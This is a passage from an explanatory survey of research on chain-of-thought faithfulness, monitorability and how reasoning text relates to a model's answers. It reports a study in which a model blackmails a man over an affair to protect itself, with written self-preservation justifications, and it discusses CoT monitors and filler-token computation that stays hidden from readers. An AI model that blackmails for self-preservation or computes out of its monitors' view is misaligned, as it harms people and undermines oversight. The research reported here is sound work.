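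To test whether "Okay" had this effect because of the training text, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller mid-training dataset and trained the model again. Answers that opened with "Chicken" were right 2.4% of the time with the original data and 37.2% with the edited data, about the same as for "Okay". Opening with "Okay" still worked after the edit, perhaps because it had already improved accuracy before mid-training. It stopped working only when the researchers also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing another question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

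The same method works on instructions. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy and "Think step by step" gave 15%.

An opening "Okay" is therefore better evidence of the kind of document a model has learned to continue than of a decision to think carefully. It also greatly affects counts of reflection. In Olmo-3-7B, 97% of answers that opened with "Okay" contained a phrase about checking, compared with 5% of those that opened with "To". Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and they suggest that such differences between models could come from the structure of the reasoning-related text in the models' training data.

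### Does later training add anything new?

Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's existing good behaviour more frequent. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recounts the best-known argument for this view, in which Yue and colleagues compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Models trained by reinforcement learning score higher when k is small, but their base models often catch up when k is large. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

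In a small example from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. Given 64 varied attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. These were easy problems, though, and the base model was right in 23.5% of single attempts.

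Pass@k can also overstate a base model's reasoning ability. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 23% of them right at least once in 256 tries. *Primitives and Paths* likewise warns against treating success at large k as a perfect measure of the limits of a model's reasoning.

A reasoning pattern can become more common without training favouring the pattern itself. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught small models to reason both forwards and backwards, then applied reinforcement learning with different mixtures of problems. The share of forward reasoning came to match the share of problems that suited it. The models had learned which pattern to use for which problem, and when one kind of problem was more common, this looked like amplification of the pattern that suited it.

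Amplification is less likely to be the whole explanation on difficult problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the number of times the model wrote "Wait" from 0.3 to 5.7 per answer. The researchers then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

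Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered only 35% of the benefit. So the opening matters here too, but much less than Wang and colleagues found for "Okay" on easier problems. The rest depended on later choices, and inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce it. Letting the base model commit to its own top choice at the same positions gave 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. The base model could evidently continue well from a good choice it would not have made itself.

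With 256 attempts per problem, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the fully trained model solved 61.4%, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made the trained model's attempts too alike.

Hu and colleagues describe opposing findings, including one that trained models can produce solutions absent from the base model's attempts. They suggest that the results depend on what the model knew beforehand. In artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped models solve new kinds of problems if they had first learned the basic skills separately, but not if they had first learned to imitate complete solutions.

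Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so no solution is strictly impossible for a base model. But if a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time, it will get all ten right once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each figure to 90%, the model will succeed 35% of the time. The base model could already make each choice, but nobody would have seen it produce the whole solution. Reinforcement learning could not have started with that problem, because the model would never have earned a reward, though it could have practised the same choices on easier problems.

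The evidence better supports the view that reinforcement learning amplifies the recurring patterns in reasoning text than that it creates them. Base models already verify and reconsider now and then, and small changes to their training data make them do so more. It is less clear whether their ability to solve problems also predates reinforcement learning. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments covered here used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and fairly short training, often applied directly to a base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a longer run of 2,000 steps, in which the model first learned mainly to present its answers correctly. Accuracy then rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the marking was lenient about format.

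## Predicting the answer from the text

There are several ways to predict a model's answer. An experimenter can stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer at once. A reader can study the text and guess what the model will answer. Someone can also make a prediction before the model has written anything. All three methods might predict 18 for the problem about Janet's ducks, but a correct prediction means something different in each case.

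### Making the model answer early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used forced answers to trace how a model's answer develops. They let the model write its whole reasoning text and split it into sentences. After each sentence they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, added the opening words of an answer, and recorded what the model wrote next. They also forced an answer before the first sentence. (The method adapts a truncation test by Lanham and colleagues.)

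Suppose a model writes six sentences about the ducks. Its forced answer is 24 before the first sentence, then 24, 18, 24, 18, 18 and 18 after each successive sentence. The answer changes for the third and last time after the fourth sentence, so the fifth and sixth count as text written after the answer settled.

The study covered four tasks: answering four-option multiple-choice questions, solving maths problems with a short numeric answer, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. Two search queries counted as the same if another program rated their meanings as nearly identical. The models were four versions of Qwen3, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives results for two of these.

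| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer never changed | Qwen3-4B: text after last change | gpt-oss-20b (high effort): answer never changed | gpt-oss-20b (high effort): text after last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 35.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 42.6% | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 64.7% | 74.7% | 19.4% |
| Tool choice | 97.7% | 41.3% | 87.3% | 53.1% |

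The figures for text after the last change in the answer apparently exclude questions where the answer never changed, because otherwise they would be close to 100% for tool choice. If those questions are excluded, Qwen3-4B's 41.3% on that task is based on only about 23 of 1,000 questions.

The paper's best-known figure is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions. This figure averages four very different tasks and apparently excludes changes that the model soon reversed. The answer changed at least once on about 81% of the maths problems. Without any reasoning text, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was also about 60 percentage points lower on those problems, compared with 15 points on the multiple-choice questions. The models can fairly be said to "decide early" when choosing tools, but not when doing maths.

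On harder tests, the share of text after the last change of answer was 49.9% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, 45.7% for the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and only 16.4% for the 2026 AIME. Ignoring brief flips between answers doubles the AIME figure to 32.9%. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise, but some could be moments when the model seriously considered another answer, and forced answers can't show which ones.

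### What text can do after the answer settles

We can tell only in hindsight that an answer has settled. Suppose a model first gets 90 of 100 problems right, then checks all its answers and fixes five of the ten mistakes. In the other 95 texts, the check comes after the answer has settled and looks redundant, but skipping every check would leave five more problems wrong. Kang and colleagues saw a drop in accuracy of about this size in *First Try Matters* when they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer.

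To decide when a model could stop reasoning, Datta and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. On the maths problems, one probe cut Qwen3-4B's reasoning text by 41% and lowered its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A more aggressive setting cut the text by 52% and lowered accuracy by 9 points. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right, but the probe could not remove all the text after the last change of answer without also stopping the model too soon on some problems.

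A forced answer also shows only the model's most likely answer at that point, so it may hide a large change in confidence. For example, the forced answer can remain C while the probability of C rises from 0.3 to 0.95, which gives the text an information gain of about 1.7 bits. The user might reasonably trust the answer more at 0.95 than at 0.3.

An early answer shows that the model could have given that answer with less text. It doesn't show that the text has no effect on the model, which might well switch if someone replaced the rest of the reasoning with a convincing argument for a different answer.

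### Predicting answers to other questions

A reader of a finished reasoning text can usually predict the answer, because the text often contains it. A harder test is to predict how the model will answer a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation passes the test if the model says this, even though not all birds can fly.

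They had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Human readers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded those for which it didn't. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model's answer matched the reader's expectation. (A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions that an explanation covers are more varied.)

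In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, rarely eat pork. From this sensible explanation, a reader would predict that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but it said the opposite.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it wrote them before answering and 83.9% when it wrote them afterwards. So writing the explanation first did not make it a better guide to the model's behaviour. Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.02), which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human approval to measure faithfulness.

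Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped. Anyone who can do the sums will predict that a competent model answers 26 if Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs, whether or not they have read its reasoning about 16. Later studies therefore ask for two predictions. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), these are

P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the reader, x the original question, y the model's answer to it, x′ the new question and e the explanation. If the second prediction is right more often than the first, the explanation was useful.

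Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a StrategyQA question and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up. Participants were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

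The participants' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question, such as which pupils get free school lunches, but were sometimes misled by a persuasive detail. One participant read that delivering mail is less dangerous than some other jobs and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models that acted as the reader gained more, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weaker one. But these models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

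Predictions are harder to score when the output is longer. As *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out, a reader who learns that a model includes the key event in every news summary can predict that a summary will mention the opening of the Paris Olympics, but not the exact wording.

### Whose explanation helps

The largest of these studies is more favourable to explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real datasets. In one task, the models judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and the second patient in each pair differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Five language models, four of them among the 18, predicted the tested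 model's second judgment with and without seeing its explanation of the first.

The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%. This was a gain of 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, which gives a score of about 36%. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

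For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Explanations were least useful on such moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6%.

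Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the first case. The score fell from 34.2% to 31.2% for Qwen3 models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models. Across five model families, the substituted explanations kept about 88% to 95% of the benefit.

The researchers emphasise the remainder, which was small but consistent. They take it as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that an outside model can't infer. The larger share matters more to anyone reading explanations. A borrowed explanation cannot have caused the first model's answer, because that model never saw it. It still helps readers predict the answer because models that agree on one patient tend to do so for similar reasons, and perhaps because any sensible explanation makes readers less quick to expect a different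 answer. Without explanations, the five readers too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer, and explanations cut the rate of this mistake by about a third to a half.

The explanations in the main experiment were passages in the model's reply. When the researchers replaced these with the Qwen3 models' raw reasoning text, the text still helped, but less. The reasoning texts averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful parts may have been harder to find in the reasoning texts. The model also wrote the explanations in response to a direct request for reasons, whereas it wrote the reasoning text to reach an answer.

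Results also depend on the questions and the reader. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five reader models that had already seen the conversation. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak readers and hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because they used a different mix of tasks.

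Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model by rewarding it when another model could read its reasoning text and correctly predict its answer to an altered question. Reader models became much better at telling whether a planted cue had swayed the answer, gaining 35 points on a score that also penalises false alarms. On ordinary related questions they gained only 2 points. Describing how it would handle a whole family of questions is much harder for a model than stating in one sentence that it followed a cue.

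### Longer texts and complete texts

*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that monitors judge a model's behaviour better when they read its reasoning text than when they see only its actions, and that they generally do better with longer texts. A longer text gives the model more chances to mention whatever the monitor is looking for.

How well a monitor can use reasoning text depends on more than the text's length. Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for informative reasoning text, then compared texts of similar length from before and after this training. Monitors did better with the texts from after training in all six comparisons. On the safety tests, the passages the monitor read were also shorter on average after training. In Mayne and colleagues' study, longer reasoning went with slightly less helpful explanations (correlations between −0.02 and −0.06), perhaps because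 models reason longer about cases that are harder to predict.

A related test measures whether the text is complete. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a reasoning text and whether the text contained everything the person would need to produce the same output, which they call coverage. Leading models scored well on both. But a model that recalled the 18 and then wrote out correct working would also score well, because a person could get from that working to 18.

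### Predicting before any text exists

If the answer is predictable before the model starts to reason, the reasoning text may seem to play no part in producing it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) investigated this for decisions to refuse or comply with a request. They gave thousands of harmful and harmless requests to four reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used a vote of four safety classifiers to determine whether each final reply was a refusal.

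The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse a request, using the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. In pairs of one refused and one answered request, the probe gave the refused one a higher score 84% to 95% of the time. Its accuracy in classifying single requests was 76% to 88%, averaged over the two groups. A similar classifier given only the first written token did little better than chance, so the signal came from the model's processing of the request. The signal grew sharply stronger near the end of the prompt.

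Next, they generated 32 replies to each request with thinking turned on and 32 with it off. Turning thinking on changed the majority verdict for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Three models became more compliant, and gpt-oss-20b refused more. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A majority verdict can miss large shifts, such as a rise in refusals from 10% to 45%, but looser criteria led to the same conclusion.

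Ri and colleagues also cut reasoning texts short after the first fifth and generated eight replies from each. They measured disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 0 if all the replies agree and 1 if they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model, compared with an expected 0.875 if coin flips decided whether each reply was a refusal. They conclude that the models mostly complete a course set early on and do little real deliberation.

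But this measure can't show that the first fifth was unimportant. If half the texts for a request always led to refusal and the other half always led to compliance, disagreement would be zero, even though the outcome would depend entirely on which text the model happened to write.

Stronger evidence comes from individual sentences. In 15% to 34% of texts, the reasoning swung at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. The researchers generated 100 replies from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no significant effect, often because nearly all the replies already had the same outcome. When a swing did have an effect, the effect was in the expected direction 87% to 98% of the time. So a few of the swings changed the outcome, but a reader could not have told which ones from their wording.

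Refusing a request may take less reasoning than solving a problem. Ri and colleagues cite two studies in which probes could often predict the final answer to easy questions from early activations, but did much worse on hard ones.

A model may need its reasoning text even if its answer can be predicted perfectly before it writes any. For example, anyone with a calculator can predict GPT-4's answers to the multiplication problems it gets right, yet Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4 depends on its written steps for multiplication. Similarly, the probe may succeed because the activations show that a request is of a kind the model usually refuses, while the model still relies on its reasoning text to arrive at the refusal. The comparison with thinking turned off is better evidence against such reliance because it removes the text.

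### When a first guess shapes the text

A model's initial preference can also influence what it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compare this to the human tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. They measured a model's prior belief by the probabilities it gives to each option without reasoning. The belief is strong if one option gets nearly all the probability, and weak if the options are close to equal. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, all small by current standards.

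The main analysis concerns Mistral-7B's answers to CommonsenseQA. When the model's prior belief was strong, it wrote shorter texts that focused on the chosen answer and gave fewer reasons against the others. Four stronger models read each text and voted on which answer it supported. The stronger Mistral's prior belief, the more often they picked the answer Mistral had initially favoured. When Mistral was confidently wrong at first, reasoning seldom led it to the right answer.

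This may partly explain why reasoning text helps more with some tasks than others. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.0% on CommonsenseQA but rose from 21.7% to 34.3% on AQuA, a set of maths problems. A calculation can lead to an answer the model would not otherwise have given, whereas almost any option in a question about everyday life is easy to justify.

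The evidence is correlational. An easy question might produce both a confident first guess and a short text, without the guess influencing the text. Wan and colleagues also averaged over questions with similar confidence before calculating many of the correlations. This removes much of the variation between individual questions, so a strong correlation does not mean that the prior belief predicts any single text well.

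If a prior belief shapes both the text and the answer, the two will usually agree even when the text has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model leans towards one of two options before it starts writing. Its text argues for that option 90% of the time, and its answer matches the lean 90% of the time, regardless of what the text argues. The text and the answer then agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a reader who always predicted the answer that the text argues for would be right that often. But replacing the text with an argument for the other option would not change the model's answers.

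## Changing the text and watching the answer

Suppose a model is working out how much Janet earns by selling eggs at 2 dollars each, and has written that 9 eggs are left to sell. An experimenter changes the 9 to 11, leaves the question unchanged, and lets the model continue. If the answer depends on the text, the model should answer 22 dollars instead of 18. Comparing unedited texts with their answers can't establish whether the answer depends on the text, because the model's initial preference for an answer could produce both.

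A changed answer is easier to interpret than an unchanged one. If the model still answers 18, it may have worked from the question without using the text. But it may also have corrected the 11 by redoing the subtraction, or relied on a step that the experimenter did not edit. Even a changed answer can mislead if it changed only because the edited text was so odd.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing

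Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning texts per question. The texts averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. The researchers altered them in four ways.

| Change to the text | What it checks for |
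|---|---|
| Cut it off after each sentence and make the model answer | Steps that come after the answer is already fixed |
| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | The same |
| Reword the opening sentences and let the model continue | Information hidden in the choice of words |
| Replace all of it with dots | Helpful computation that the words don't describe |

If the answer changes when researchers cut the reasoning text or insert a mistake, that suggests the text matters. Rewording the text should not change accuracy if the model uses the ordinary meaning of the words. Replacing the text with dots should not help if the benefit comes from the content.

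In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. For the mistake test, another model changed the 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was the nearest option. If it had chosen 7.2% again, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the model had followed the mistake.

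To summarise the results, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the text came before the cut or the mistake. They measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the answer never changed.

| Questions | Area, text cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
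| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning text changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. It could also influence answers without improving them. On LogiQA the model often changed its answer, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag its accuracy fell by nearly five.

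Dots did not raise accuracy on any set and slightly lowered it on two. Rewording made little difference. The model that did the rewording never saw the question, so it was unlikely to add hints. These results are evidence against hidden computation and secret codes as explanations for the benefit of written reasoning, at least in this model.

Researchers still use all four tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), for example, uses them to compare reasoning in languages with more and less training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole text with a single "..." because an earlier study found that repeated dots gave less reliable measurements.

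### Needing the text and using it

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they wrote no reasoning text. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little accuracy from reasoning text. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, answers changed less often for larger models and for easier sums.

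They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, and suggested choosing a less capable model when a faithful explanation is important. But part of the trend follows from how the measure is calculated. A model that scores 96% both with and without the text must give the same answer to at least 92% of questions, so the measure can't exceed 8%, however closely the model follows its text. A low value shows that the model doesn't need the text for most questions, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the text when it has one.

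The mistake test doesn't have this limit, since a capable model could still follow a planted error to a wrong answer. It gave higher values than cutting on every set of questions, though it ranked the sets in nearly the same order. Some of the planted errors may have been harmless, because the model that wrote them produced a plausible mistake only about 80% of the time.

### Corrupting one step at a time

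An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured the model's confidence. They corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", deleted everything after it, and looked at the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Their measure has two parts:

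lead = (highest logit of a correct answer − highest logit of any other token) / S

score = 100 × (original lead − lead after corruption) / |original lead|

If the lead drops from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 5, the score is −25. Ye and colleagues include S, the typical spread of the model's logits, to make different models comparable. But S divides every term in the second formula and cancels out, so the division by the original lead is what puts models on a common scale.

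Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, the average score was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61 for Gemma-2-9B, so the corrupted steps mattered a great deal. PrOntoQA uses made-up categories, with steps such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus". DeepSeek-Coder scored 84 on it and Llama 21, while Gemma scored −52 even though it answered 99% of the questions correctly. They infer that Gemma already had the answer and that its text hindered it. However, the corrupted texts were also shorter than the originals, so Gemma may have benefited from the missing steps rather than the error.

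The study's best-known result is a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the text, after which steps have little effect or a harmful one. Ye and colleagues define the horizon as the step, excluding the first, whose corruption has the largest average effect. Later steps therefore have smaller effects by definition, but those effects are not necessarily close to zero.

In the step counts that Ye and colleagues report, the horizon falls between 63% and 100% of the way through, and only three of the nine model and task combinations fall within 70–85%. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last of 16 steps, so no steps follow it. Corrupting a late step also leaves the earlier ones intact, and they acknowledge that these may already be enough for the answer. The results fit Datta and colleagues' finding that answers often settle before the text ends, but 70–85%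 is not a safe general rule for where to cut a text.

### Writing the rest again

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the model doesn't write a step at all, rather than when the step is corrupted. They had the model continue the text 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times with the sentence kept, then compared the final answers in the two groups.

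The rewritten texts often begin with a paraphrase of the original sentence, which reveals little about that sentence's importance. The researchers therefore counted only texts that began with a sufficiently different sentence. They measured the difference between the two sets of answers by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

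"Thought Anchors" studied 20 texts by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard maths problems. When the researchers interrupted the model and forced an answer, calculations seemed to matter most. When they let it write the rest again, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence, including those where the model reconsidered an earlier step.

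One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first. It gets 419,430, calculates that this takes 19 binary digits, flags the conflict with 20, checks its arithmetic and identifies the leading zero as the cause.

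The chance of a correct final answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this jump, because sentence 13 contains only a plan and the model can't yet give the right answer. Later calculations seem unimportant when the model rewrites the text, because a model that has decided to convert the number will do the conversion anyway, but the answer still depends on the result. The two methods can therefore rank the same sentences differently and both be right, because forced answers show where the result appears and rewriting shows where the model chooses the approach that leads to it.

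In another experiment, the researchers left the text unchanged but blocked the model from using one sentence while it processed later ones. The effects agreed with those from rewriting in 19 of the 20 texts, but only weakly (an average correlation of 0.20). Blocking a sentence measures only its direct effect on each later sentence, whereas rewriting it also measures effects that pass through the sentences in between.

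The model solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time. A sentence can more easily change the outcome of such a problem than of an easy one, where almost every line of reasoning reaches the right answer.

### Edits the model would not have written

Rewriting also has the advantage that the model produces all the text itself. At each point, many sentences could come next, and the model samples one according to their probabilities. Comparing what follows different sentences from the same starting point is therefore much like running a randomised trial.

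In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared such natural alternatives with edits from outside. In their main scenario, a model could protect itself by threatening to reveal a man's affair. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's texts in different contexts. For the natural version, they let the model write many possible next sentences and chose ones with the intended meaning.

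The handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, while the natural ones had much larger effects and some eliminated it altogether. Yet the plan the model wrote immediately afterwards shifted about as often for both kinds, after 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of natural ones. Macar and colleagues report that models tended to ignore foreign sentences or soon write over them, which would explain why the handwritten sentences' immediate effect didn't last.

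In the earlier tests, the mistakes that Lanham and colleagues planted came from another model, so a model that recovered from them may have depended on its text more than the results suggest. Using alternative sentences that the model might write itself has limits too. A sentence that expresses doubt may also propose a different plan, and the experiment measures only their combined effect. The method also can't measure the effect of a sentence that the model would never write, such as an error in a sum that it always gets right.

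Models can also restore an idea that an experimenter removes. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to remove an idea before it stayed out of the rest of the text. Statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had more effect. The researchers conclude that the statements of self-preservation are probably justifications for the blackmail and not causes of it. This conclusion applies only to the written sentences, since a tendency to protect itself could still influence the model without appearing in the text.

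### When dots do help

Rows of dots did not help in the early experiments by Lanham and colleagues or in Wei and colleagues' control. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that dots can replace written steps on certain artificial tasks in models trained for it, but this depended on the training data. When the researchers mixed examples containing dots with examples whose steps were adapted to each problem, the dots gave no benefit on the longer problems. On a shorter problem, one model trained on this mix exceeded 95% accuracy with dots, but it still reached 93% with a tenth as many, so it was barely using the dots.

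Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and included five worked examples with the same kind of filler. On a task called two-fact addition, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a task about the positions of letters, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

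Dots give the network more positions at which to compute, but they don't record any results. A written result, such as a 9, goes back into the network at its first layer and can start a new chain of computation, while a result computed at a dot is available only to higher layers. This may be why dots produce modest gains compared with written steps. Still, the gains show that some large models can do useful computation while writing text that reveals nothing about it.

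### Reasoning about the wrong maze

If the words needn't describe the computation, a model might also learn from words that describe something else. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with models they trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens.

The reasoning text was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* explores a maze cell by cell and always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of two numbers, the distance travelled from the start and an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Each entry in the log gives a cell's coordinates and these two numbers. A program can check such a log completely, unlike ordinary prose.

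The researchers trained some models on mazes with matching logs. They trained other models on mazes with swapped logs, so that each maze had its own correct path but the log of a different maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes the models solved.

| Training mazes | Logs in training | Tree-like mazes | Random-wall mazes | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
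| Tree-like | Matching | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tree-like | Swapped | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random-wall | Matching | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random-wall | Swapped | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped logs did as well as the others or better, even though none of their correct answers followed a valid log. The swapped logs contained no information about the mazes they accompanied, so the improvement over training without logs can't have come from what the logs meant. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it came from consistency. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the logs, then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%.

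Valid logs and correct answers also did not always occur together in the models with matching logs. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the random-wall model's accuracy on its own kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

This test of validity is strict, because one illegal step invalidates a log with hundreds of entries. A model that got each of 300 entries right 99.9% of the time would produce a fully valid log only 74% of the time. More importantly, the main comparison is between models with different training, so it shows that a model can benefit from learning to write irrelevant text, but not that a model with matching logs ignores what it writes. Showing that would require changing the log during a test.

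### Shuffling the words

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, changed the text during a test, using ordinary language and recent models. One model wrote a reasoning text, the researchers shuffled it to various degrees, and then a model (sometimes the same one) read it and answered. These are the accuracy figures, in per cent, for one of their eight pairings of models.

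| What the second model read | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | MATH-Hard (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning text | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Blocks of five words shuffled | 81.3 | 65.7 |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Original text | 84.2 | 72.3 |

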